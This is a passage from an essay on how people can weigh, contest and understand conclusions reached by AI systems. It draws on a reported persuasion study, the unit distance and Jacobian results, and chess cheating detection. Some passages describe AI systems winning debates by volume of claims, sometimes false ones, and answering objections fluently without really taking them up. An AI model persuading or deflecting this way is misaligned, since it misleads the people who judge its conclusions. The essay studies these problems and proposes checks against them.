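|---|---|---|
| Dry solvent, high temperature | Works | Fails |
| Wet solvent, low temperature | Fails | Works |
| Dry solvent, low temperature | Works | Works |

If only the last run works, water and heat are each enough to spoil the reaction, and each system has identified one of the two causes. If all three runs fail, something else is wrong.

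She should also ask each system for probabilities. If one gives the dry, hot run a 90% chance of working and the other gives it 15%, a success is six times as likely by the first system's estimate. If both give a run a 90% chance, its result can't help her choose between them.

Before the test starts, she should write down the predictions, the yield that counts as success and how dry the solvent must be. Otherwise the losing system can suggest afterwards that the solvent was still too wet. A colleague who doesn't know which flask is which should measure the yields, and neither system should choose which measurements to keep.

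Neuroscientists did something similar with two theories of consciousness in a study published in *Nature* in 2025. Supporters of both theories agreed on conflicting predictions in advance, and researchers committed to neither theory tested them on 256 people. The results contradicted important predictions of both theories, but neither side gave up its theory, so even a well-run test may narrow a dispute without ending it.

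The chemist should therefore record what remains unsettled, including which explanations still fit and what further result would distinguish them. Watson argues that non-experts should suspend judgement while specialists disagree about the facts. The chemist may not be able to wait that long, but she can look for a choice that is safe under either explanation. If the dry, cool run worked and the other two gave unclear results, she can keep the solvent dry and the temperature low while someone finds out which condition mattered.

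## Challenging a conclusion on which AI systems agree

When the chemist's two AI systems disagreed, she could look for a mistake where they differed. A specialist who doubts a conclusion shared by every system doesn't have that clue. Suppose a town wants to drink from an old well, and six AI systems from different companies all conclude from the survey data that the water is safe. The town's hydrologist, who studies how water moves underground, suspects that solvent from a former dry cleaner's is reaching the well. The systems have predicted contamination more accurately than she has in the past. She needs to know how strongly their agreement supports the conclusion, and what she can still object to if the support is strong.

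### When agreement is evidence

Scientists sometimes agree because they know something, and sometimes because they share a bias or want to present a united front. The philosopher Boaz Miller, in *When is consensus knowledge based?* (2013), argues that a consensus is evidence for a claim only when shared knowledge is the best explanation of it. He proposes three conditions for identifying such a consensus, which can be met to varying degrees.

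One condition is that the parties mean the same thing and use the same standards of evidence. Miller's example of failure is the 1994 United Nations population conference in Cairo, which reached agreement partly by leaving terms such as "family planning" open to interpretation. AI systems could fail in the same way. One may call water safe if it meets the legal limits, and another if an adult could drink it for a year without falling ill. The hydrologist can check for this by asking each system what it means by "safe" and which measurement would change its answer.

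Miller also wants different kinds of evidence to support the conclusion, and nobody to ignore or suppress evidence against it. He thinks the independence Goldman had stressed matters only because people who reach their views separately usually use different methods. The hydrologist should therefore count lines of evidence instead of systems. If all six systems relied on the same twelve water samples, she has six readings of one line of evidence. Their agreement would count for more if one had modelled groundwater flow and another had compared the chemistry of neighbouring wells, even if they had shared their results.

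The remaining condition is social diversity. Miller imagines a consensus that passive smoking does not raise the risk of lung cancer, supported by several kinds of studies, all funded by tobacco companies. The evidence is varied, but the funding explains the agreement better than knowledge does. A consensus should therefore include people with different interests and backgrounds. This diversity also guards against influences that nobody has thought of.

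It is hard to say what would count as social diversity among AI systems. Using models from six different companies is not enough, because those models share many errors. Asking one model to answer as a Kenyan nurse and then as a Danish engineer changes its style more than its sources. And if the companies had all trained their systems to repeat official advice on drinking water, the systems would agree whether or not the advice was right.

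The philosopher Jacob Stegenga thinks diversity is helpful but not necessary. According to Miller's *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*, he asks instead whether the procedure took in all the available evidence, judged it by several criteria and limited people's freedom to interpret it. These tests are easier to apply to machines. But they cover only the evidence that exists, and in the tobacco example the companies chose which studies to fund.

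For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors wrongly agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. Miller describes several separate influences that favoured this view. A prominent scientist had apparently refuted the rival bacterial theory in 1954, physiologists thought the stomach too acidic for bacteria, and drug companies earned more from long-term acid treatments than they would from one course of antibiotics. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria to make his case, and he and Robin Warren later won a Nobel Prize. Six AI systems trained on the medical literature of 1980 would very probably have agreed that the cause was acid.

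A consensus that fails Miller's conditions may still be right, and the well may be safe. But the hydrologist should judge the evidence itself and give no extra weight to the number of systems that accept the conclusion.

### What it means to take up an objection

The view that criticism is a route to knowledge is an old one, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* finds versions of it in Charles Peirce and Karl Popper. The philosopher Helen Longino turned it into a standard for whole communities in *The Fate of Knowledge* (2002). Data support a theory only if one makes background assumptions, and people who share an assumption rarely notice it. Longino therefore thinks a community is objective to the extent that it exposes its assumptions to criticism, which requires four norms:

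- Venues: critics have public places to object, such as journals and conferences.
- Uptake: the community responds to criticism and changes its views when it should.
- Public standards: critics and defenders can appeal to the same known criteria.
- Tempered equality: a person's say depends on ability and relevant expertise, and on nothing else.

Goldman objected that creationists with their own journals could satisfy a loose reading of these norms, while biologists who ignore creationists would fail a strict one. Miriam Solomon and Alan Richardson pointed out that bad theories can survive even where the norms hold. The norms are better understood as giving mistakes a fair chance of being noticed.

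Venues and public standards are the easiest to provide for AI conclusions, since the town can open a public file and publish its definition of safe water. Tempered equality is harder to apply, because a literal reading might silence the hydrologist, whom the systems outperform. But the norms exist to expose shared assumptions. Someone who predicts less well can still notice an assumption that six better predictors share, much as human players found blind spots in Go programs far stronger than themselves.

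Uptake is the hardest, because AI systems can answer an objection quickly and fluently without taking it into account. The research agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested added caveats in response to fatal and trivial objections alike. Suppose the hydrologist objects that the limestone under the town is cracked, so water travels faster than the systems assume. If they reply with forty pages of fluid dynamics that she can't follow, she can't tell whether the reply deals with her point.

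Uptake can still mean that a sound objection would have changed the conclusion. The town can test this without understanding the systems' reply. It secretly alters a figure in some copies of the data, raises the error as an objection, and sees whether the systems change their answer. It also raises some objections it knows are baseless. If the systems change their answer after both kinds of objection, they are yielding to anyone who objects, and if they change it after neither, objecting is pointless.

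The hydrologist can also ask for a reply that includes a prediction. If cracks matter, the solvent level in the well should rise soon after heavy rain. She can check this by having a laboratory test samples of the well water.

### What a surpassed specialist can still contest

The hydrologist may be unable to fault the systems' calculations, but the conclusion also depends on the question people asked and the data they supplied. If the town asked whether the water meets the legal limits, she can point out that the law sets no limit for one of the chemicals the solvent turns into underground. If the town collected all twelve samples in a dry August, she can object that they provide little evidence about the water in April.

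She can also ask whether a general finding fits local conditions. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, rain carried radioactive caesium onto the hills of Cumbria in north-west England. The government restricted the movement and slaughter of sheep there. It expected to lift the restrictions within three weeks, because scientists believed that the soil would soon bind the caesium. Their belief was true of clay soils, but plants in the acid, peaty soil of the hills kept absorbing the caesium. The last restrictions in Britain ended in 2012.

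The sociologist Brian Wynne, who interviewed the farmers for *Misunderstood Misunderstanding* (1992), found that officials had also ignored the farmers' knowledge of sheep. Scientists fenced sheep into small plots to test a mineral that might absorb the caesium. The farmers warned that sheep used to open hillsides would not thrive in pens, and the scientists later abandoned the experiment. The farmers couldn't have measured caesium, but they could tell that the experiment's conditions were unlike those on their farms. An AI system might have identified the problem too, but only if someone had described the pens and the hills to it.

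### The same evidence and two decisions

A specialist can accept everything the systems report and still dispute how much error is tolerable. In "The Scientist *Qua* Scientist Makes Value Judgments" (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that evidence never proves a hypothesis, so anyone who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly want more assurance that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

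Suppose the town estimates a 97% chance that the well is clean, after allowing for the systems' shared errors. Using the well would save $100,000. If the town only waters its parks from the well and the water turns out to be polluted, cleanup will cost $200,000. If people drink the polluted water, illness and compensation will cost $20 million.

| Use of the well | Expected saving | Expected loss | Certainty needed to go ahead |
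|---|---|---|---|
| Watering parks | $97,000 | $6,000 | 67% |
| Drinking | $97,000 | $600,000 | 99.5% |

Suppose AI systems agree that a town's well is safe, there is a 97% chance they are right, and using the well would save $100,000 if they are. The expected saving is $97,000, and the expected loss is 3% of the cost of a mistake. On the same evidence, the town should water its parks from the well but not drink from it, because a mistake about drinking water would do much more harm. More accurate systems wouldn't settle the matter, because the certainty required rises with the harm a mistake would do. At 99.9% the town could drink the water, but not if a mistake would do $200 million of harm, which would require 99.95% certainty.

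Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and let others weigh the consequences. This seems a sensible division of work between AI systems and a town council, but the systems would still make some value judgements because, as Rudner had already pointed out, settling on a probability is itself a decision that the evidence is good enough.

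Heather Douglas added that such decisions arise much earlier, when researchers describe their data. In "Inductive Risk and Values in Science" (2000), she discussed liver slides from rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Pathologists who evaluated the same slides in 1978, 1980 and 1990 counted different numbers of tumours. As with the fainting fits in drug trials, how a pathologist should count a doubtful slide depends partly on whether needless regulation or a missed cause of cancer would be worse.

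An AI system also has to decide how to treat doubtful cases, and a figure of 97% doesn't show what it decided. The hydrologist can ask what the six systems did with samples in which the laboratory detected no solvent. Counting those samples as zero makes the well look cleaner than counting them as just below the smallest amount the laboratory could detect.

### The sociologist who passed as a physicist

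Raising such objections well requires understanding the subject, but perhaps not the ability to do research in it. Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a specialty, from interactional expertise, which is fluency in its language and judgements without that ability. People acquire interactional expertise by talking with specialists over a long time.

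Collins tested the idea on himself. He had studied gravitational-wave physicists for decades but had never done their research. A physicist in the field wrote seven questions, and Collins and a second physicist from the field each answered them. One question asked whether a radio wave striking a detector with electrically charged mirrors could have the same effect as a gravitational wave. Nine specialists then compared the two sets of answers. As *Nature* reported in 2006, seven couldn't tell which set came from the physicist, and the other two thought Collins was the physicist.

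The test involved one unusually well-informed sociologist, Collins, answering questions that needed no calculation. It is good evidence that someone can become fluent in a field without practising it, but it doesn't show that fluency is enough to find a mistake. Someone like Collins could probably challenge the question, the choice of data or the tolerance for error, but would have been much less likely to find OPERA's loose fibre. The test has also lost most of its value for deciding whom to listen to, since a 2026 language model would probably pass it and could give anyone the answers.

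Interactional expertise depends on other people doing the work. If AI systems took over all research in hydrology, newcomers could still become fluent by talking to the systems, but they would learn which assumptions are normal from the same systems they might need to challenge. A field that wants independent critics therefore needs some people who still take samples and build models, even if the systems do it better.

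### Losing to a better persuader

Suppose the hydrologist takes her objection to the town council, one of the systems answers her, and the council sides with the system. A study first released in June 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), suggests that her defeat would be weak evidence that she was wrong. The study comprised four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told the participants which kind of partner they had.

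The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a chat on an unrelated topic, and the AI systems moved it by 4.6 points more. The AI systems beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and members of the public by 8.2. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to a canvasser raised the average gift by about 7 pence, and talking to Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by about 21 pence.

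The systems' lead over the debaters seems to come from the amount of information they gave. The systems wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the systems to roughly the debaters' message length and speed, the systems' lead over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also very poor at noticing when a partner's claims were false.

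When the researchers contacted participants again 5 to 10 months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The participants were paid volunteers discussing public policy, not specialists judging a technical claim. Those who knew more about an issue were somewhat harder for the AI systems to persuade, but the systems still had a lead of 5.4 points among them, compared with 7.0 among those who knew less.

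The experiments did not measure how often an AI system wins when it is wrong about a fact, but that rate affects how much its victory should change someone's mind. As a hypothetical example, if a system would persuade the council 90% of the time when it is right and 75% of the time when it is wrong, its victory multiplies the odds that it is right by only 1.2, which should move someone from 50% confidence that it is right to about 55%. If an opponent of ordinary skill would win 70% of the time when right and 30% when wrong, its victory would justify moving from 50% to 70%. Watson makes the related point that failing to persuade people does not make someone wrong, using the example of Cassandra, the prophet of Greek myth whose true prophecies nobody believed.

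The council can reduce the system's advantage by limiting each side to the same small number of written claims and having someone check them before the vote.

### Objections that only delay

Hearing every objection can also do harm. A few scientists, notably the biologist Peter Duesberg, have denied that HIV causes AIDS. Around 2000, President Thabo Mbeki of South Africa took their view seriously, and his government was slow to provide antiretroviral drugs. Harvard researchers estimated in 2008 that more than 330,000 people had died because of the delay. Companies have also paid to spread doubt about the harms of tobacco and about climate change. AI systems can now write thousands of competent-looking objections within hours.

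Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner (2015) proposed a test for harmful dissent, which Miller summarises. If the systems had instead agreed that the well was polluted, and the dry cleaner's insurer had paid for a study denying it, Biddle and Leuschner would call the study harmful if it met all four of their conditions. First, wrongly rejecting the conclusion would have severe consequences, as it would for people drinking solvent. Second, the research breaks accepted standards, for example by leaving out the samples nearest the shop. Third, it protects a business from needless costs by exposing the public to more danger. Fourth, those costs and that danger fall largely on different people.

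Kristen Intemann and Inmaculada de Melo-Martín ask who should judge whether a dissenter's concerns are genuine, and when a community may stop responding. They also warn that demanding a united front from scientists before acting can silence legitimate critics. AI worsens the problem of who judges, because the systems whose conclusion is in dispute could also label objections as obstructive. Kirstin Borgerson's partial remedy is to separate the certainty needed for action from the certainty needed for knowledge. People have less to gain from inventing an objection if it no longer stops a town from acting.

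A fair rule for hearing objections would then have several requirements:

- The objection names something people can check, such as a definition, a measurement, a local condition or a cost. The objector needs no credentials and doesn't have to win a debate.
- She discloses who is paying her and says what result would make her withdraw.
- The reply is no longer than the objection and includes a claim that she, or someone she trusts, can test.
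- A person with no stake in the answer chooses the test, and spends more on it when a mistake would do more harm.
- Until the result arrives, officials act on the costs of being wrong in either direction.
- Once the test is complete, the matter stays closed unless someone brings new evidence.

The hydrologist could meet these terms on a single page. She objects that the samples were taken in a dry month, asks for more after heavy rain, and agrees to withdraw her objection if samples from three storms contain no solvent. Meanwhile, the town keeps its current water supply. The insurer could also meet the terms once, but it couldn't reword the same objection and submit it every month. If thousands of objections arrive, an AI system that took no part in the original conclusion can sort them, and people can read a random sample of those it rejects.

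The rule would still exclude some people who are right but can't yet say what to test. It would have admitted Marshall, because he identified a bacterium that other doctors could look for and a cheap treatment they could try.

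## Explaining AI results: relays, interpreters or directors

The hydrologist could object to the systems' conclusion because she understood what it depended on. The number theorist is in a weaker position. When she told the government office that the AI system was usually right, she acted as a relay, someone who passes on a conclusion without adding any reason to believe it.

Weinreich (2026), in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, fears that mathematicians who publish proofs that AI systems both wrote and explained will be messengers, like a novice who uses an old chess trick to play two grandmasters at once, copying each one's moves against the other. The novice is sure of one win or two draws, but nobody would give him credit for the play.

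An expert who endorses every answer adds no more warrant than the guru's followers in Goldman's example. She adds warrant only if she catches mistakes. Suppose 95% of the system's proofs are correct and she never rejects a correct one. Her endorsement raises the office's confidence from 95% to about 97% if she catches 40% of the wrong proofs, and to about 99.5% if she catches 90% of them.

Experts can also be useful as interpreters or directors of AI results. An interpreter makes a result clear enough for people to explain, use and argue about. A director chooses the questions and decides what the answers mean for the people who need them.

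### Why facts are easier to pass on than understanding

A person can learn a fact by being told it by someone reliable, but many philosophers deny that she can gain understanding this way. In an example from Duncan Pritchard, a house burns down because of faulty wiring, and a parent tells a small child that this was the cause. The child now knows why the house burned down. But he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire, so he couldn't say whether turning off the electricity would have prevented it.

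Paulina Sliwa disagrees, arguing in *Understanding and Knowing* (2015) that understanding is a form of knowledge, which suggests that people can pass it on as they pass on other knowledge. In *Testifying Understanding* (2017), Kenneth Boyd defends the more limited claim that testimony can transmit understanding when the subject is easy enough for the listener. For example, an adult who hears about the faulty wiring understands at once because she already knows that bad connections get hot.

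Boyd's point seems right, and it means the listener's background matters. The same explanation from an AI system may help a specialist understand a result but give everyone else only a fact.

### From a proof to a textbook

Digestion is Terence Tao's word for making a correct proof clear, connected and usable by others. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, an essay based on his lecture at that summer's International Congress of Mathematicians, starts with the simple goal of solving as many problems as possible. He then adds to it each time he finds that it leaves out something mathematicians want, and ends with five stages:

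1. Generation: a person or a machine produces a proof.
2. Verification: people or software confirm that it is correct.
3. Exposition: someone writes it so that other mathematicians can follow it.
4. Publication: editors and referees accept it, and mathematicians begin to use its ideas in their own work.
5. Absorption, which Tao calls canonicalization: the result enters textbooks, often with a better proof than the first one and with its links to other results made clear.

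AI has sped up the first two stages most. Tao thinks its record on exposition is mixed, because AI systems write clean prose but often explain trivial steps at length and new ones too briefly. He expects this to improve, but warns that a proof can also be too smooth. When a human author struggles with a step, the writing usually shows it, perhaps in an unusually careful lemma, and readers learn where to slow down. As a young man, Tao wrote frustrated notes all over a difficult 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain, and he says he learned how Bourgain thought by struggling with it.

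The last two stages depend on people, many of them unpaid volunteers. Proofs could arrive faster than people can absorb them, which Tao calls proof indigestion. In a lecture at Caltech on 9 October, which The Indian Express reported, he described open problems as "lighthouses" that guide exploration. Failed attempts on a problem can teach mathematicians more than its solution does, so he now considers it harmful to optimise blindly for solving problems.

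He proposes that authors should not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it, even if software has verified the proof. This is a good test for a relay if the audience asks questions, since an author could rehearse a talk that an AI system wrote. The rule needn't stop anyone from using the result before an author can give such a talk.

Weinreich doubts that digestion can replace authorship. He argues that mathematicians understand best what they have written up themselves, and that checking large numbers of machine-made papers sounds boring. But he also proposes letting anyone who shows that they understand a paper as well as an author would become its co-owner, even after publication. This would reward much the same work that Tao wants rewarded.

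### The unit distance problem

The best example of digestion so far concerns a question Paul Erdős asked in 1946. If you place n points on a plane, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart?

A square grid can have many pairs of points one unit apart if you choose the unit carefully. In a large grid of points with whole-number coordinates, each inner point has 4 neighbours at distance 1 but 16 at distance √65, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes that distance the unit. The prime factors of 65 are 5 and 13, which both leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Multiplying 65 by another prime of this kind, such as 17, doubles the number of neighbours to 32.

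Larger distances need larger grids, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better, meaning that for any fixed ε > 0, the number of pairs would stay below n^(1+ε) once n was large enough.

On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the unit distance conjecture. Nine mathematicians examined the proof and published a shorter version with their own comments. *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) explains how the proof works.

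The proof needs many complex numbers of size 1, because adding one of them to a point moves the point by exactly one unit. Dividing a complex number by its mirror image produces such a number. For example, (2 + i)/(2 − i) equals (3 + 4i)/5, which has size 1. Erdős's grid uses only numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers. The model used richer systems called number fields, which also contain solutions to other polynomial equations. A field's degree is the number of independent directions its numbers have.

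In each field, the proof collects many numbers of size 1 and a set of points that they connect. These points lie in a bounded region of a high-dimensional space, and the proof projects them onto the plane. It repeats this in fields of higher and higher degree. In most sequences of fields, the points would spread out too thinly for this to work, but a 1964 theorem of Golod and Shafarevich gives an infinite sequence in which they don't.

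Suppose, for illustration, that a field of degree d gives at most 100ᵈ points and at least 110ᵈ pairs one unit apart. Since 110 is about 100 to the power 1.02, the number of pairs is at least the number of points to the power 1.02, however large d becomes. Any fixed power above 1 refutes the conjecture. In the mathematicians' version, the power is 1+ε, where ε is only about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, so the number of points, n, would need roughly 5 × 10³⁶ digits before n^(1+ε) was twice n. Within a day, people on the website MathOverflow were discussing how large the power could be, and *Optimizing Explicit Unit-Distance Lower-Bound Certificates* (2026) lists several later attempts to improve it.

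### What the mathematicians added

The model's proof was already correct, and Daniel Litt, one of the nine, quickly convinced himself of this. Will Sawin then found a simpler argument. The model had used many primes once each, and he saw that a single prime, such as 101, would work if used many times. The group also traced the main ideas to earlier papers, and Melanie Matchett Wood said the AI's paper should have cited some of those papers.

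Sawin also explained why people had missed the argument. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick one richer field and take more and more of its points. This gives the same result as Erdős's grid whichever field you choose, so nothing suggests that changing fields would help. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for a counterexample, but only in fields of limited degree.

Sawin's remarks on a related question are the clearest sign that people understood the proof, because someone who knew only that it was correct could not have predicted his answer. He asked whether the method could reduce the number of different distances among n points. In the unit distance problem, each suitable prime at least doubles the guaranteed supply of numbers of size 1. In the related problem, a prime of size 101 improves the count by only about 1%, too little to make up for what is lost by moving to higher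 degrees.

The simplified proof also gives some further reason to accept the conclusion, because it gets there by a partly different route. *Beyond the Library* (2026) later added further support with a 14,831-line Lean version that assumes two older theorems.

It is less certain how much anyone learned about geometry. Thomas Bloom gives "a moderated yes" to the question of whether people learned anything, because the proof shows that number theory is more relevant to such problems than they had thought, but it introduces no powerful new geometric tools. Wood believes the same experts could have found the counterexample a month earlier if someone had brought them together to look for one.

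The Fields Medallist Timothy Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints from which experts could reconstruct it. Here the hints might be to look for a counterexample, to generalise Erdős's grid, and to let the degree of the field grow while the primes stay small. This supports Boyd's view of testimony, because a few sentences give an expert much of the understanding, though other readers need a graduate course first.

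### The Jacobian counterexample and the Riemann proof

The Jacobian conjecture was that a function built from polynomials must be reversible overall if it is reversible near every point. The counterexample that Levent Alpöge found with Claude Fable 5 turns three numbers into three others. It is reversible near every point, but (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all give (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this, but the formula looks like an unlikely coincidence, because the calculation that shows it is reversible near every point could have produced about 1,300 unwanted terms, and all of them cancel.

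A day after the announcement, Tao explained most of what seemed miraculous about the counterexample in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new. He starts by multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one. For example, (x − 1) times (x − 2)(x − 3) gives the same cubic as (x − 2) times (x − 1)(x − 3), so you can't tell from the cubic alone which pair produced it. But if you already know roughly what the linear factor was, and it shares no root with the quadratic, you can recover the pair exactly, so the multiplication is reversible locally but not globally.

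Tao still has to show that ordinary three-dimensional coordinates can describe a suitable collection of these pairs. He does this by calculation and recovers Alpöge's formula, apart from minor changes of variable, but admits that he has no fully satisfactory geometric reason why this step works. *Jacobian Conjecture*, by Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen, explains less. It accounts for which combinations of variables appear in the formula but not for their coefficients.

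Weinreich dismisses Tao's post as a report of AI-generated thoughts, but Tao disclosed only that he had discussed aspects of the problem with a chatbot and used it to confirm several calculations. Even if the chatbot had supplied the main idea, Tao would have done more than relay it, because readers could still follow the explanation and test it.

Efforts to explain the Riemann proof had barely begun by the end of November. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. He replaced a calculus technique in that proof, which fails for whole numbers, with a chain of mathematical transformations, and Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. He warned that his account of Claude's parts, drawn from a machine-written summary, "might make zero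 sense". He had directed the work, but for those parts he was a relay. He said he intended to understand the argument and write it up properly.

Datta (2026) reports in *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle* that one team had compressed the proof to about 76,000 lines. At ten seconds a line, reading it would take about 26 working days, compared with 24 years for the original. But the main idea can still be hard to find in shorter code. Understanding AI reported that the proof was too long and rough to tell whether it contained ideas useful elsewhere.

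### Whether people should still do the research

Such results raise the question of why people should do research at all if machines do it better. In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) answer that one essential aim of science is lasting human understanding that a community shares. They consider this understanding valuable in itself, but also argue that people need it to notice and correct failures, and that a society can't govern itself without understanding what it relies on.

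They derive a two-part test for giving a task to AI:

- Human understanding: the scientific community must still be able to understand, defend and contest the resulting claims, and must keep the skills to do so.
- Human direction: accountable people must decide which questions matter and what the findings mean for human purposes.

For example, AI can search for and screen papers for a review, because most of the understanding comes from combining the papers' findings. It can't replace an anthropologist who lives with the people she studies, because her relationship with them is her research method.

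Heidari discloses that Claude suggested the wording of the test, which she adopted with minor changes. The test permits this if she and Mohseni can defend it themselves.

They also want papers to label AI-found results as verified or understood. A verified finding has passed accepted checks, and an understood finding is one that people can also explain, defend and contest. The unit distance result is both, but the Riemann proof is only verified. A paper that relies on a finding nobody understands should say so, and researchers should first try to explain findings that many others depend on or whose failure would do serious harm.

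One objection is that people could die while researchers wait to understand a result. Heidari and Mohseni reply that doctors can use a treatment that has passed its trials before anyone can explain it, as they did with general anaesthesia for more than a century. This largely answers the objection about using treatments, but the test also applies to how researchers find them. A team that wants to skip understanding during urgent research needs an exception, which requires exceptional stakes, public disclosure, a democratic decision and priority for explaining the results later. The democratic decision could cause a deadly delay unless someone had prepared for it in advance.

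Heidari and Mohseni admit that money spent explaining a treatment that works cannot be spent finding another. The expense seems worthwhile for a drug that millions of people take, but harder to justify for one of a thousand laboratory enzymes.

Another objection is that scientists have always depended on work they don't understand. Heidari and Mohseni reply, much as Koskinen argues about instruments, that somebody else used to understand the work, whereas nobody may understand an AI result. This reply is less convincing if an AI system can answer questions and find its own faults. Heidari and Mohseni think people would still need an independent check until they could confirm the system's reliability and aims without relying on AI. They accept that this reason would then weaken, and that the remaining reasons would be the value of understanding in itself and the value of self-government.

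### Other views of what explanation is for

Long before AI could prove theorems, the mathematician William Thurston judged mathematicians' work by whether it "enables people to understand and think more clearly and effectively about math" (*On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, 1994). He drew on his experience in the 1970s, when he proved so many theorems about foliations, which divide a space into layers, that other mathematicians left the subject. He thought plenty remained to be done, but he had given them answers without enough of the background they needed to go further. When he later worked on three-dimensional spaces, he put more effort into teaching his way of thinking, and the field grew.

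One man's account suggests that even correct human proofs can drive people out of a field. Vamsi Pritham Pingali, a mathematician in Bengaluru, told The Indian Express that OpenAI's model had "solved entire research programmes" and left young researchers little time to adapt.

The philosopher Yehuda Rav made a related argument with an imaginary machine called PYTHIAGORA that could tell mathematicians whether any statement was true. Enayat (2026) explains in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence* that Rav thought proofs also provide methods and connections to other problems, which a bare verdict would not.

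AI systems may soon explain results better than people do. Gowers expects them to become good at building theories and asking interesting questions, and an AI tutor could adapt its explanation to each reader. This would threaten the interpreter's job but not the aim of human understanding, and Heidari and Mohseni accept that people can gain real understanding with AI's help. Researchers could test Weinreich's claim that people must write up a proof themselves. Some students would study an AI explanation while others wrote their own, and then both groups would try to adapt the proof to a new problem.

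Some people care more about controlling nature than about understanding it. If a vaccine works, patients have little reason to care whether anyone can explain why. But control without understanding can fail when conditions change. From the 1790s the British navy prevented scurvy with lemon juice, without knowing what in the juice worked. It therefore couldn't predict which substitutes would work, and in the 1860s it switched to West Indian limes, which contain much less vitamin C. Scurvy later returned on polar expeditions, and some doctors blamed tainted meat.

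### What each role adds

Experts can take different roles with the same result, and what they add depends partly on how much other people can already check.

| What the expert does | Example | Adds warrant? | Adds understanding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats the system's answer | The number theorist | No | No |
| Checks the argument | Litt on the unit distance proof | Yes | Mainly her own |
| Finds a simpler proof | Sawin's single prime | Yes | Yes |
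| Explains a result anyone can check | Tao on the Jacobian counterexample | Very little | Yes |
| Chooses the question | Akhil Mathew, who prompted the Jacobian search | No | No |

Mathew's part comes from *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026). Choosing a question can determine whether the answer is useful, though it doesn't make the answer more likely to be right. A director can also add warrant by deciding what checks a result must pass before anyone relies on it.

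An interpreter gives people more reason to believe a result only if explaining it could have exposed a mistake. If the number theorist just put the system's summary into plain English for the office, she might help the staff understand the argument, but she would give them no further reason to believe it. She should therefore tell them which parts she has checked herself.

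## Keeping experts competent: chess and Go after superhuman engines

The number theorist must keep her ability to check proofs if she is to tell the office which parts of a proof she has checked. Chess players have had to keep up their skills alongside stronger machines since May 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Go players have had to do the same since March 2016, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. On the whole, players of both games have improved, though they are no longer the final authority on which moves are good.

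### Who judges a move

Before chess engines (programs that play chess) were strong, two grandmasters could disagree about a move for years. Now anyone with a phone can settle most of these arguments in seconds. A spectator who barely plays but is following along with an engine may know that the world champion has made a mistake before the champion does.

Commentators kept their jobs, but the work changed. Broadcasts show an engine's evaluation beside the board, so viewers already know who is winning. The commentator explains why and judges whether a person could reasonably have found the best move. Coaches use similar judgement to decide what to teach. If an engine rates a move slightly higher than the alternatives, but the move works only if the player then finds ten more exact moves, a coach may recommend the second-best move because her pupil can remember the plan behind it.

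Arbiters still rule on chess disputes, and the International Chess Federation (FIDE) still awards titles. Engines play better than any human, but they have no authority to decide anything. Cheating cases show why the difference between skill and authority matters.

A player who secretly consults an engine will tend to choose its moves. Ken Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, estimates how often an honest player of a given strength would choose the engine's moves in the same positions. If the estimate is half the time, an honest player has only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of choosing the engine's top move in at least 125 of 200 positions. But if officials screen 50,000 honest players, about a dozen will match the engine that often by chance, so officials need a stricter threshold or other evidence, such as a hidden phone. The method can also miss a strong player who gets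 help with only one move in a game.

In September 2022 the world champion, Magnus Carlsen, withdrew from a tournament in St. Louis after losing to the 19-year-old Hans Niemann, and later said he believed Niemann had cheated. Niemann admitted cheating in online games when he was younger but denied ever doing so at the board, and Regan found no evidence that he had. An engine could grade every move Niemann played, but it couldn't show whether he had found the moves himself. FIDE's ethics commission eventually fined Carlsen €10,000 for withdrawing without a valid reason.

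### What players learned from the machines

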